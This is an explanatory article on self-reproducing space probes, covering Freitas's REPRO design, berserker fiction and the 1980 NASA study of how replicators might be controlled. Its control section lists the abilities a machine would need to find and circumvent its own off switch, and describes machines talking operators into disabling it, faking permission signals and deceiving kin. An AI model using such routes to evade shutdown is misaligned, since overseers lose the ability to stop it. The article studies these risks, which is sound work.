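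Freitas arrived at the 52 years by choosing the two 500-year periods, taking the masses of SEED and the unfuelled ship as given, and solving for the growth rate and the size of FACTORY that would fit. The figure is therefore not a prediction of how fast machines could copy themselves. He then found that robots of plausible productivity would fit within those masses, with 18 percent of FACTORY's mass to spare, but he had to assume that several technologies would improve tenfold. If the refineries were no better than the lunar aluminium plant he took as his model, they would weigh about 590,000 tonnes, far more than all of FACTORY. The calculation makes REPRO look less absurd than one might expect, but it doesn't show that anybody could build it. Freitas called the paper a demonstration of plausibility and said it was not a blueprint.

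Such slow growth would make REPRO much easier to stop than the factories in the NASA study, which doubled every year. A report from Barnard's star and the order sent in reply would take about twelve years in total, during which SEED would grow by about 17 percent. At 100 light-years, the exchange would take 200 years and SEED would grow about fourteenfold. So whether an order can arrive in time depends on the growth rate as well as the distance.

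The order helps only if the machines obey it, and REPRO's computers need considerable independence. Freitas says the Daedalus computers could operate alone for 50 to 100 years, vary the goals in their own software, and exercise something like intuition. He expected REPRO's computers to be at least ten times more complicated. They would have to choose the moon, run the factory for centuries, and deal with unforeseen emergencies. In his introduction he calls each probe an "independent agent".

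Freitas also considered what would happen if SEED were left to grow for longer. After 1,000 years, FACTORY would weigh 270 million tonnes and could build three probes every two years. After 1,500 years, it could build them so fast that it would use up the entire moon, enough material for about 40,000 probes, in 33 years. He presents this as an interesting way to exploit exponential growth. But the version that consumes the moon differs from the modest one only in when SEED stops making more of itself and starts making probes. If the instruction to switch failed, a slow, rather cautious design would grow uncontrollably, without any change in its machinery or any desire to escape.

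### When does copying pay?

Freitas roughly estimated that REPRO would cost $10^{14}$ dollars, about a hundred times as much as Daedalus, so it would have to explore at least a hundred times as many solar systems to be worth the money. Valdes and Freitas therefore compared two ways of exploring the galaxy. In the first, a civilization keeps building ordinary probes at home, one every ten years. In the second, it spends 100 years building a single self-reproducing probe and leaves the rest to the probe's descendants. All the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and need a year to explore a system.

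If each ordinary probe visits one star, the number of stars explored grows steadily, by about one star per decade. A thousand stars take roughly 10,000 years. Self-reproducing probes start much more slowly, because a factory needs 500 years to grow and another 500 for each probe it makes. But if every probe has $m$ offspring and this continues for $G$ generations, the total number of stars is

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots + m^G.$$

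With ten offspring each and six generations after the first probe, that is 1,111,111 stars.

Valdes and Freitas found that ordinary probes do better for up to about 1,000 stars, or a distance of about 100 light-years. Beyond that, self-reproducing probes do better than ordinary probes that visit only one star each. Ordinary probes can stay competitive by visiting many stars in turn, but past about a million stars, or 1,000 light-years, self-reproducing probes still do better. These limits hardly changed when they varied the probes' speed from 1 to 50 percent of the speed of light, or the time to build an ordinary probe from one year to 100. Launching several self-reproducing probes at the start also made little difference.

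They also compared costs. Let $q$ be the price of an ordinary probe that visits $n$ stars, and $Q$ the price of the first self-reproducing one. Exploring $N$ stars with ordinary probes costs $qN/n$, while the self-reproducing programme costs $Q$ however many stars it reaches. Copying is therefore cheaper when

$$N > \frac{Qn}{q}.$$

If a self-reproducing probe costs 100 times as much as an ordinary probe, and each ordinary probe visits one star, self-reproducing probes become the cheaper option beyond about 100 stars. Ordinary probes would still return information faster until the number of stars reaches about 1,000.

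These arguments support a limited expansion. In the model, the designers set how many offspring each probe has and after how many generations reproduction ends, so that the probes build no unnecessary copies. Each new probe gets its own region to explore or divide among its descendants. A civilization that wanted to survey a million stars would therefore have a good reason to build self-reproducing probes, but no reason to let them keep reproducing afterwards. If they did continue, it would be because something had failed or the civilization had some further purpose.

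Valdes and Freitas concluded that an alien probe found in the solar system would most likely have come from within about 1,000 light-years if it was an ordinary probe, and from much farther away if it was self-reproducing. In the second case, the civilization that launched the first probe might have information about that probe's descendants that was tens of thousands of years out of date.

### Whose moon is it?

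The cost comparison leaves out the metal and fuel that every probe after the first takes from a solar system that others may own or want. Near the end of his paper, Freitas asks whether an intelligent species owns its sun and planets, and whether the answer changes if the species has no advanced technology. He also asks whether visitors may take a system's resources if its inhabitants fall below some level of intelligence, and whether REPRO should have built-in rules for what to do when it discovers life, like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He leaves these questions open.

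Freitas estimated that the atmosphere of a gas giant contains enough fuel for about $10^{13}$ probes, and a single large moon enough molybdenum for about 100,000. A system's inhabitants would therefore hardly notice the material lost to a factory that produced a hundred offspring. But he doubted that people would be pleased if an alien craft landed on one of Jupiter's small moons and began to reproduce without permission. He wrote that they would probably see it as one of Dyson's "technological cancers loose in the Galaxy" and try to destroy or disable it.

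It is unclear where Dyson used those words, because Freitas puts them in quotation marks but gives no reference. Dyson's 1972 lecture deals with self-reproducing machines, but the phrase isn't in the full text that McNeil posted. The phrase also conflicts with the lecture, in which Dyson calls the machines "obedient slaves" in space, though he warns that they offer "a rapid road to ecological disaster" if people use them unwisely. Dyson may have written or said the words elsewhere, or Freitas may have been quoting from memory. The published paper may also give a source, because the text on Freitas's website is from an earlier draft, with a warning that the two may differ substantially.

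Freitas's comparison with cancer doesn't quite fit the REPRO on Jupiter's moon. A cancer consists of the body's own cells, which no longer respond to the controls on their growth, but the REPRO may be working exactly as its makers intended. Being unwelcome to the people it visits doesn't make it a runaway, and its makers might recall it if someone could ask them.

From Earth, though, it would be hard to tell a SEED that will stop growing after 500 years from one that will keep growing until the moon is gone, at least until the 500 years were up. Freitas's estimate that the loss would be negligible applies only to the SEED that stops. People who attacked the probe might be destroying a harmless one, but if they waited to find out, they would face a factory nearly 800 times heavier than the SEED that had landed.

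## The berserker: fiction about machines that outlive their makers

In 1980 Freitas wondered how people would react to an alien machine reproducing on one of Jupiter's moons, a question science fiction writers had been answering for years. Their best-known machines of this kind are the berserkers, enormous armed spacecraft that go on killing everything alive long after their builders have died. Fred Saberhagen introduced them in *Without a Thought* (1963), seventeen years before Freitas published his design and a century after people began to fear that machines might breed.

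### Machines that breed

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler applied Darwin's new theory to machinery and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He noted that machines already helped to make other machines, though he joked that courtship between steam engines was still a long way off. According to *The Next Evolution*, a chapter from a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, Butler thought machines would probably look after people well as long as the machines needed them for maintenance and reproduction.

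Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. If that was already impossible, he added, the harm was done, because people had raised a race of beings they could no longer destroy. This is an early version of the claim that people can lose control of machines for good. In Butler's letter, people can't get rid of the machines because they depend on them, and no machine escapes or disobeys.

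In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler answered the objection that machines don't really reproduce because people have to build them. He pointed out that red clover can't reproduce without bumblebees, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers, the first to be called "robots", kill nearly all of humanity and then find they can't make more of themselves because one of the humans has burned the formula. According to *The Next Evolution*, Čapek was the only one of the early writers it covers to seriously consider human control over machine reproduction. Butler and Bernal thought people could probably keep control only by giving up technological development altogether. Other writers were less gloomy. In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), a machine that provides for everyone leaves the planet for its people's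 own good, because they have started to worship it.

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955) comes much closer to the runaway probe. After a nuclear war, automatic factories keep using up scarce raw materials to deliver goods that the survivors would rather make for themselves. The survivors can't persuade the factories to stop, so they lure two of them into a war over tungsten. The war ruins the factories, but machinery deep underground still works, and it shoots out metal seeds that open and begin to build miniature factories. Some of the seeds may be leaving Earth, and *The Next Evolution* counts "Autofac" among the stories in which robots travel to other worlds in place of people.

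Dick's factories never rebel, but keep following a wartime order that no longer suits the people it was meant to help. The berserkers also began with an outdated purpose, though without the uncontrolled growth that the seeds add in Dick's story.

### The first berserker

In *The Berserker Story*, Saberhagen (1977) recalled how little thought he had given the berserkers when he invented them. In the early summer of 1962, he was well into an adventure story about a game-playing computer made of boxes and beads when he realized that his hero had no enemy. He typed a new opening paragraph about a vast fortress with nothing living aboard, which its "long-dead masters" had set to destroy anything that lived. Frederik Pohl, the editor of *Worlds of If*, bought the story for 50 dollars and changed its title from "To Move and Win" to "Fortress Ship". SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* dates its publication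 to January 1963 and its present title, "Without a Thought", to the 1967 collection.

In the story, a berserker almost as wide as New Jersey is within reach of several defenceless colonies. It can turn the surface of a planet to dust and steam in two days, and has recently done so. Two small human ships are trying to hold it in place until a third arrives, because people have learned to attack with three ships at once. The berserker has a beam that stops any brain, human or electronic, from planning or predicting, and the victim doesn't notice the loss. The berserker can't tell from a distance whether the beam is working, so it challenges Del Murray, the pilot of the nearer ship, to a simplified game of checkers by radio.

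Murray's only companion is Newton, an animal that can follow pictures but can't reason. Murray could give Newton a card for every position, marked with the best move. But the commander of the other ship sees that a player who follows cards always makes the same move in the same position, whereas a person makes mistakes, changes strategy and improves.

Murray solves the problem with a couple of hundred small boxes. Each has a position drawn on its lid and contains six beads of each colour, with one colour for each possible move. Newton finds the box that matches the board, takes out a bead without looking, and makes the move for that colour. Whenever he loses a game, he throws away the beads he used in it, so a move that always loses disappears after six defeats. Newton loses the first four games, then begins to draw some, and finally draws every time. The berserker goes on adjusting its beam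 until the third ship arrives, and the three ships together destroy it.

The method also works outside fiction. In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built a matchbox machine that learned to play noughts and crosses. Martin Gardner explained the idea in *Scientific American* in March 1962, a few months before Saberhagen wrote the story. Saberhagen doesn't say where he found the method.

The berserker loses because it treats learning as proof of a working mind, and a set of boxes can learn without one. Nobody in the story tries to switch it off or give it a new order. Its builders made its tactics unpredictable, and people believe it chooses them by the random decay of atoms in a block of radioactive material, but its purpose never varies. The commander can work out why it wants to play checkers because he knows it will attack as soon as it is sure Murray is helpless.

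### From one ship to a self-replacing fleet

The berserker of 1963 doesn't copy itself, so it isn't yet a runaway probe. It also doesn't keep itself in good repair. Earlier attacks have left holes in it the size of Manhattan, and it can detect that the damage is weakening it. A thousand years earlier it would have swept aside the ships it now faces, so without repairs it might eventually have broken down by itself.

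Pohl liked the ship better than the rest of the story and asked for more. *Berserker* (Saberhagen, 1967) collects eleven stories, presented as the visions of an alien historian who can see into the minds of people and machines. The berserkers are weapons left over from a war between two alien races, which later books call the Builders and the Red Race. The Builders made them to exterminate the Red Race, which they did, and soon afterwards they exterminated the Builders as well.

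By 1977 the berserkers in the series also had secret automated bases, where they could repair and improve themselves and build more of their kind. Saberhagen mentioned these bases when explaining why his villains, unlike Sherlock Holmes, never had to grow old. Pohl had worried that *Stone Place*, published in March 1965, would kill off all the berserkers and end the series.

In Saberhagen's *Stone Place*, a human fleet attacks about 300 berserkers. A count after the battle lists 90 as destroyed and 176 as captured or wrecking themselves, which leaves about 34. Saberhagen wrote that the berserkers came back "as briskly as dandelions". If the survivors could build copies, they could restore the fleet in a little over three doublings. Reproduction therefore gave Saberhagen new enemies however many battles the humans won. He doesn't say he introduced it for this reason, but the explanation fits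 the way he tells the story.

The machines seem to have become more intelligent as well. The first story describes an "unconscious" war by a machine that is half genius and half idiot, while the official description of the 1967 collection describes self-aware computers more intelligent than any human. They also became more flexible. According to the fan magazine Dark Worlds Quarterly, the title character of the second story, "Goodlife" (December 1963), is a man a berserker has kept alive. The series later uses "goodlife" for anyone who helps the machines in order to survive. In the reference publisher EBSCO's summary of "Smasher" (1978), a berserker ship carries small machines shaped like horseshoe crabs, meant to creep across the seabed to human settlements and take them apart.

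### A weapon that mostly obeys

The berserker's main failure is its wrong or outdated purpose. Its makers ordered it to destroy life, and it does. It can spare a useful traitor without breaking that order if the traitor helps it kill more people, and even the first berserker promises only that it won't kill Murray "right away".

Whether the berserkers' order became outdated or was wrong from the beginning depends on what it was. If the Builders wanted the Red Race dead, the order became outdated when the last of the Red Race died. But an order to destroy all life was wrong from the beginning, because it covered the Builders too. The later books also leave open the possibility that the Builders exempted themselves and an unknown malfunction erased the exemption. In that case the disaster began with drift, and the machines have since been faithfully carrying out a corrupted order, which their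 victims couldn't distinguish from the original one.

Evasion of control plays a smaller part than one might expect. Saberhagen described his idea as "automated war machines that no one can turn off", which leaves open whether they ever had an off switch, and the first story doesn't mention one. The berserker in that story defends itself well and has perhaps learned to be wary over centuries of fighting, but a weapon can defend itself against enemies without ever resisting its owners.

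The berserkers multiply surprisingly slowly. According to *Stone Place*, the galaxy's living things had been fighting them for 50,000 years, and merely knowing that 300 of them existed might once have destroyed all human hope. If those 300 were only a millionth of the total, and the whole population descended from one machine, there would be 300 million berserkers after about 28 doublings, one every 1,800 years. Battle losses would explain some of the slowness. The NASA study's factories, which doubled every year, would have passed 300 million in 29 years. People fear the berserkers mainly because a single one can kill a planet, much less because of how quickly they multiply.

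### Lem's swarm and Bear's planet-killers

*More Recent Developments* lists Saberhagen, Poul Anderson, John Sladek and the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem among the notable writers of the 1960s who used self-reproducing systems. Lem's *The Invincible* (1964) also has machines that outlived their makers, but these have evolved. A spaceship's crew land on a desert planet to find out what happened to a sister ship, and encounter clouds of tiny, insect-like metal machines. One of the scientists works out their likely history. An alien ship left automata stranded there millions of years earlier. They repaired and rebuilt themselves and competed for energy and materials, and the large, clever ones lost to small, simple ones that could act together as a swarm.

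Nothing is left of the makers' purpose. The swarm defends itself with magnetic fields that wipe its attackers' memories, but otherwise ignores them. It doesn't hunt for life on other planets. It has drifted from its original purpose for so long, and in so large a population, that evolution now shapes its behavior.

In *The Invincible*, Lem avoids the main objection to drift as a source of dangerous machines. His machines have no makers left, so a mutation doesn't have to break anyone's control, and the lines that could no longer reproduce have died out. Over millions of years, evolution could plausibly produce replicators that nobody designed. But these machines competed on one planet, so selection favored surviving there and gave them no drive to cross space and destroy life elsewhere. The novel therefore makes long-term drift more believable, but it doesn't make a berserker much more likely.

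The machines in Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987) are as deadly as Saberhagen's and considerably more devious. Some give people in different places conflicting accounts of why they have come, while others prepare to blow the planet apart. Earth is destroyed, and only a few people escape, with the help of a rival group of machines. By the time Bear wrote the novel, scientists had already borrowed the berserker to explain why we hear nothing from other civilizations.

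Bear's probes copy themselves, and their makers built them to remove possible rivals. The makers may be long dead, or they may be alive and satisfied with the results. If they are alive and satisfied, the probes aren't runaways, because nobody has tried to stop them and failed. People on Earth would die either way, but finding the makers to force them to call off the attack would make sense only if they still controlled the probes. In the sequel, *Anvil of Stars* (1992), survivors set out to find the makers and punish them.

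### Fear before engineering

| Year | Fiction | Theory and engineering |
|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Butler: machines as humanity's successors | |
| 1929 | | Bernal: inhabited globes that reproduce |
| 1948 | Sturgeon: a war machine outlasts its war (February) | Von Neumann: how a machine could copy itself (September) |
| 1955 | Dick: factories that scatter seeds | |
| 1960 | | Bracewell: a messenger probe that does not reproduce |
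| 1963 | Saberhagen: the first berserker, which does not reproduce | |
| 1964 | Lem: a swarm produced by evolution | |
| 1974 | | Arbib: self-reproducing messengers |
| 1977 | Saberhagen: berserker bases build more berserkers | |
| 1980 | | Freitas: the first engineering study of a self-reproducing probe |
| 1987 | Bear: probes that destroy Earth | |

The first berserker, which appeared seventeen years before Freitas's study, couldn't reproduce. A fairer comparison is with the berserkers that could, which Saberhagen had described by 1977, three years before the study but after Arbib's proposal. "Autofac" appeared twenty-five years before the study. Since both the self-reproducing berserkers and "Autofac" predate Freitas's study, which was the first engineering design, the fear can't have come from that design.

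The idea of a weapon that outlives its war also has little to do with theories of self-reproduction. Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" appeared in February 1948, seven months before von Neumann gave his Pasadena lecture. SF Encyclopedia describes its "Invader" spaceship as a doomsday machine, left over from an interstellar war and programmed to wipe out organic life. Saberhagen wrote in 1977 that he hadn't been aware of any earlier use of the idea when he began his series. In an interview with Knowles (1991), he named Sturgeon's story and said he couldn't claim to have originated the idea.

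Saberhagen (1980), in *The Berserker Series*, wrote that the berserker had seemed "not so much an invention as a recognition". He was remembering this many years later, but his accounts agree with each other, and the acceptance note he quotes from Pohl supports his claim that the ship played only a small part in the original plan. He may have been recognizing the nuclear weapons of his own time. In 1960, Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* had discussed a "doomsday machine", a device that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. Saberhagen doesn't mention Kahn, so this is only a guess, but it would explain why the first berserker didn't need to be able to copy itself.

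The publication dates leave other questions of influence open. Von Neumann had published his theory by 1951, so Dick could have heard of it before he wrote "Autofac". Freitas could have read about berserkers, although his paper starts from von Neumann's theory and the Daedalus starship. We also can't tell from the dates whether the stories later biased arguments about AI.

### Why nobody built in a stop

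The stories give no clear reason why the Builders left out a way to stop the berserkers. The first story hints at one, because the Builders went to great lengths to keep their enemies from predicting the machine. An off switch would have been an even worse weakness, since an enemy who discovered the code could have disarmed every berserker at once. In a war of extermination, the Builders might have preferred a weapon that nobody could recall to one with that risk.

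The risk that the enemy would steal a stop code explains the lack of a stop command better than the lack of a time limit. A berserker designed to shut itself down after 100 years would have had no code to steal, and the killing would have ended some 49,900 years before the battle in *Stone Place*. The Builders may have left out a time limit because the Red Race could have hidden until it ran out, or because they expected to be around to give new orders. But a species willing to release such a weapon had good reason to consider what would happen if it lost the war, or if both sides did.

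Saberhagen also does not explain how the berserkers' order survived 50,000 years of repairs and redesigns. The machines learn human languages and rebuild themselves in new forms, so nearly everything about them can change except their purpose. Freitas, by comparison, gave REPRO six copies of its plans for a project of only 1,000 years.

Some of these gaps probably have more to do with storytelling than with engineering. Saberhagen needed an enemy that could return in the next issue, so a berserker with a reliable time limit would not have suited his stories. The lack of one is therefore weak evidence that real designers would forget to include it.

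Dick had already written about makers who did take precautions. In "Second Variety" (1953), the United Nations, at war with Russia, builds small killing machines called claws, which are supposed to spare anyone wearing a special wristband. The claws reproduce, improve themselves and end up devastating both sides.

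## The off switch, the generation counter and gray goo: can replicators be kept under control?

The United Nations in Dick's story relied on a wristband. In the summer of 1980, a NASA team had to decide which precautions would suit a real self-replicating factory, and ended up asking whether a clever enough machine could defeat all of them.

Freitas and Merkle recount that the leaders of the ten-week study had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems because the subject was controversial. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, had praised such systems in a speech the year before. In the third week he joined the discussions and insisted that somebody look at them, so Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen broke away to form their own team. They had a good economic reason to be interested. A NASA workshop in 1979 had estimated that an ordinary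 factory, starting with 100 tons of equipment on the Moon, would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while a self-replicating one would need less than twenty.

Most of the team's chapter is about building such a factory, but a few pages discuss what might go wrong. The team distinguished two dangers that are easy to confuse: artificial intelligences might become adversaries even if they never reproduced, and replicators might become a threat however unintelligent they were.

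### Rules that a machine could rewrite

The team used its literal-minded bulldozer driver to show how hard it is to tell a machine what "good" means. People want machines to do what is good for them, even when they forgot to specify it or couldn't define it if they tried. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. The team thought the laws were an excellent statement of what people need but didn't explain how to get it. To follow them, a robot would need common sense, intelligence and consciousness as well as a rule against injuring people.

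These qualities might arise by themselves as computers grew more complex. The team warned, without explaining why, that the outcome could be catastrophic for mankind if consciousness came before the other three conditions held. A conscious machine without intelligence seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe, much less likely than an intelligent machine without consciousness.

In the passage, "Good, 1965" refers to "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", a paper by the statistician I. J. Good about machines that design better machines. "Hogan, 1979" is *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, a novel by James P. Hogan in which scientists put an AI in charge of a space station and provoke it to find out whether people can still switch it off. The team cited the novel when it warned of "a totally uncontrolled experiment", but the book is not identified as fiction in Freitas and Gilbreath's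 reference list. The study inspired a later Hogan novel, according to Freitas and Merkle. No science fiction writers took part in the study, though Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle had attended a symposium that helped to set its goals.

The team doubted that any built-in rule would last. A machine that can reproduce in unfamiliar surroundings probably has to rewrite some of its own programs, so it might program its way around a rule. Engineers could put the rules in permanent hardware, but clever software can sometimes get around hardware, and a machine that repairs itself can rewire it. They could also spread the rules throughout the machine, hoping it would never understand enough of itself at once to remove them, but the team thought this might be useless too.

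Engineers might also leave the restraints out of the machine's stored description, so that it had no record of them. The team doubted this as well, because a machine like Laing's could find them by inspecting itself. A simpler objection applies to von Neumann's scheme, where a restraint missing from the description would also be missing from the next generation.

The team concluded that nobody could absolutely guarantee the good behavior of an intelligent replicator, any more than of a person. But it thought people could teach machines right and wrong, and that machines would probably keep to a moral standard more faithfully than people do. This can be reconciled with the argument about rewriting rules if the machine rewrites itself to serve its basic goals. It would then remove a rule that blocked those goals, but would have no reason to delete a moral standard that was one of them. However,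 the team had no method for giving a machine such a goal, and no evidence that teaching would do it.

### The unpluggability problem

The team gave two reasons why people might not always be able to pull the plug, an option that reassures some who distrust computers. First, people might depend on the machines too much to turn them off. The team asked whether people could unplug all their computers, or the Social Security Administration, and thought that undoing the industrial revolution would kill hundreds of millions of people. Samuel Butler had made much the same point in 1863, and it doesn't require the machines to be clever. Second, a machine might learn to stop people from pulling the plug, as people learn to defend themselves from one another.

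The team first asked whether it was logically possible to build into a replicator a mechanism that would let an outsider interrupt it, and that the replicator could not bypass by reprogramming or rebuilding itself. The team then rephrased this as whether it was impossible to build a machine whose plug nobody could pull. These questions differ because a careless or hostile builder can leave the mechanism out. If a secure mechanism exists, the answer to the first question is yes, but the answer to the second is still no.

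The team answered neither, and moved on to something engineers could investigate more easily: what is the least sophisticated machine that could discover and circumvent a disabling mechanism placed inside it? It thought such a machine would need at least four abilities. For the factory on the asteroid, with a cutoff relay somewhere in its wiring, they would work roughly like this:

1. *Concept formation*, which the team also called class invention or "abduction". The factory has to arrive at the idea that one of its parts is there to disable it.
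2. *Self-inspection*. It has to find the relay.
3. *Automatic programming*. It has to write itself instructions for dealing with the relay.
4. *Reconfiguration*. It has to change its own hardware, which matters most if the "plug" is a physical part.

The team thought that a machine lacking any one of these probably couldn't prevent its own deactivation. It called whether all four would be enough "an urgent subject for further research". Self-repair already gives a replicator much of the second and fourth abilities, so most of the protection has to come from limiting the first and third. That might be possible for a supervised factory on the Moon, but it is much harder for a probe that has to cope alone with a solar system nobody has seen.

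Probably not all four are necessary. The team was thinking of a lone machine that tampers with itself. A machine that could talk its operators into disabling the switch would not need to rewire anything, and a replicator could leave its own switch alone and build offspring without one. A loose connection could also disable the switch in a machine with none of the four abilities.

The list also covers what a machine could do but not why it would do it. Elsewhere in the chapter, the team described design requirements that suggest possible reasons. Replicators working on their own might need primitive survival instincts, and they would have to resist corrupting signals and commands, including those from outside the system. A stop order from Earth would also come from outside, so the factory would need a way to tell genuine orders from corrupt ones. If it mistakenly rejected a genuine stop order,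 it would disobey even without any desire to survive.

### Three controls, near Earth and far away

The simplest control the team proposed was a *generation counter*. Each machine's instructions contain a number that drops by one with each new generation, and machines that get zero build nothing. If every other machine builds two copies and the first one starts at ten, the population stops growing at 2,047.

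The counter suits a distant probe because it travels with the probe and needs no signal from home. But reproduction doesn't depend on it. In von Neumann's scheme the counter belongs with $F$, the extra equipment, so a copying error can destroy it and leave the machine able to reproduce. Suppose this happens once in a million copies. Among the 2,046 copies in the example, the chance of any failure is about 0.2 percent. If the makers set the counter to 40 instead, there would be about 2.2 trillion machines, and the counter would have failed in around two million of them. A counter is therefore much more reliable when the makers set it low.

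People might also remove the limit on purpose. The team considered selling sterile "mule" factories that lacked something they needed to reproduce, and expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would restore it. In 2022 Ellery proposed a limit modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as a cell divides, until the cell can no longer divide. Most cancers, however, get around the biological limit by rebuilding their telomeres.

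The second control was *a radio signal that cuts the power* to one factory, a group of them, or all of them. The team thought this would be comparatively easy because a factory gets its energy from a central power plant that can be cut off, whereas a living body produces energy in every cell.

Such a signal will always catch up with a probe, however distant, because radio waves travel faster than any probe. If a probe is ten light-years away and receding at 12 percent of the speed of light, an order sent now will reach it in about 11.4 years. But the machines multiply in the meantime, and the order works only on copies whose receivers still function.

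A safer design would make the machines stop when they receive no signal. Freitas and Merkle cite the rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots, which require a robot's motors and weapons to lose power within one second after its transmitter stops. A probe's makers could likewise send a continuous signal permitting it to reproduce. Stopping the probe would take just as long as before, but a broken receiver would now prevent it from reproducing instead of letting it reproduce unchecked. Machines whose makers had died out would stop as well, so a berserker with this rule would not have fought on for 50,000 years. However, any long interruption to the signal from home would end the expedition. A clever enough machine could also still bypass the circuit, or build a transmitter and send itself the signal.

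The team was less confident about small machines, of 100 to 10,000 kg. Once there were many of them, keeping control might be almost physically impossible. The team preferred to build in a solution from the start, for example by designing the machines to stop reproducing when they became crowded. If people had already lost control, they could send *predator machines*, which would attack one type of replicator or dismantle any foreign machine they met. The team claimed that even a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population if they destroyed machines much faster than the machines reproduced.

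The predators would also have to start in time. Suppose the replicators double every year, and a factory on Earth sends ten new predators a year, each able to dismantle five replicators a year. After $t$ years there are $10t$ predators, which destroy $50t$ replicators a year, so the number of replicators $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x \ln 2 - 50t.$$

The predators eliminate the replicators only if $x$ starts below $50/(\ln 2)^2$, or about 104. If the replicators start at 100, their number rises to about 337 and falls to zero after a little more than seven years. If they start at 110, they permanently outgrow the predators. The population takes only seven weeks to grow from 100 to 110.

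Near Earth, people who had started too late could build more predators. At another star there would be no factory to supply more, so the predators' numbers could grow only if they reproduced too, which would leave their makers with two populations of replicators to control.

### Would copying errors set the probes free, or finish them off?

Any safeguard built into a probe has to remain intact as the probe is copied. Freitas assumed a mutation rate of about one in a million, which he considered typical of genes, and estimated that significant evolution would take at least a million generations. At roughly 1,000 years per generation, that is at least $10^9$ years. Exploring the Galaxy would take about $10^7$ years, so he expected little evolution in the first waves of probes.

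He thought sexual reproduction would change this considerably. Two probes might land on the same moon, compare their stored plans, and build offspring together. Useful changes could then accumulate in parallel, and separate species of machine, possibly including predators and prey, might appear within 1,000 to 10,000 generations, or $10^6$ to $10^7$ years. Makers who were worried about control could avoid this design.

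Freitas's estimate is more reassuring about evolution than about single faults. If an error occurs once in a million copies, one line of descent would go roughly a million generations before suffering it, but a population of a billion probes would suffer about a thousand such errors every generation. A new kind of machine would require many successive changes, but a single error can cause a probe to lose its generation counter. The error rate per probe may also be higher than it looks. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* criticizes an earlier argument that compared probe copying to cell division in the human body, because each probe would probably contain a large number of cell-like components as well as complex software.

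Once there is some variation among the machines, selection can make them disloyal or deceitful without anyone programming them to be. The NASA team pointed out that a machine that neglected its other work to reproduce would leave more descendants with the same habit. Machines that happened to help their own kind and dismantle others would spread too. After that, a machine that gave false signals of kinship could get repairs and energy from unrelated machines, and so build more copies of itself.

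#### Hardware that wears out

Errors in hardware have nearly the opposite effect. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Axel Kowald borrows a model from the biology of aging. Each generation of probes has only a fraction $q$ of its parents' performance, so after $n$ generations performance has fallen to

$$S(n) = q^n.$$

A probe can't reproduce once its performance, $S$, falls below a threshold, $S_d$. Copying also takes longer as performance declines, in proportion to $1/(S - S_d)$. Kowald assumed a 5 percent loss of performance per copy, a threshold of 10 percent, and an initial copying time of 500 years. With these values, the lineage fails after 45 generations. If stars are five light-years apart, the probes never get more than 225 light-years from home. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and need another 114,000 years for the next 100.

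The number of generations is $\ln S_d / \ln q$, so it depends heavily on the loss per copy. If the loss is 1 percent, the probes last about 230 generations and reach 1,150 light-years. To spread over 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Galaxy, they could lose only just over 0.01 percent per copy.

In this model every line of probes eventually fails, because $q$ is always less than 1. Living cells can avoid this because, above a certain level of accuracy, their errors settle at a steady rate. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that did the same, but argues that nobody would have a motive to. Makers who live at most a few thousand years would want quick results from nearby stars, and a slightly less accurate probe can copy itself faster.

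That seems a reasonable guess about most makers, but a single civilization with longer plans would be an exception. Each generation of tools also doesn't have to be worse than the last. Toolmakers can grind three plates against one another in turn to produce flatter surfaces than any they started with. Kowald's model is therefore a plausible explanation of why many expansions might stop, but only a weak reason to think that all of them would. Makers who want to keep control could deliberately limit the accuracy of replication, as an additional generation counter that a software error couldn't reset.

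#### Why the predator models disagree

Mutant probes that consume other probes might also limit the number of probes. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated 500 stars, each with populations of ordinary probes and mutants that prey on them. He used the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard model in ecology in which predators die out without prey. In most cases, the populations reached a balance or kept oscillating, and many ordinary probes survived. In a test with one star that could support 20,000 ordinary probes, their number settled at about 1,000.

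*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* changes one assumption, with a very different result. A mutant that has begun to prey on other probes can presumably still mine rock. If $x$ is the number of original probes and $y$ the number of mutants, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy - Bx, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \delta xy - \gamma y + Ay + Bx.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the growth rate of the originals, $\beta$ and $\delta$ describe the effect of predation on each population, $\gamma$ is the mutants' death rate, and $B$ is the small rate at which originals turn into mutants. The new term is $Ay$, the mutants' growth from raw materials. If $A$ is greater than $\gamma$, the mutants multiply even with no originals left to prey on. Once $y$ exceeds $(\alpha - B)/\beta$, the originals lose more probes than they build and die out, while the mutants spread in their place.

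A third argument uses only geometry. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, the original probes spread from home as an expanding disk. A mutant that appears later starts a smaller disk, and if its descendants travel no faster, they never overtake all the originals. If mutants arise in several places around the home star, they might still enclose the originals.

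| Model | Can mutants reproduce without prey? | Does it include travel between stars? | What happens to the original probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgan | No | Yes | Many survive |
| *Lotka-Volterra Models* | Yes | No | They die out and mutants replace them |
| *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes* | Not decisive | Yes | Those at the outer edge escape |

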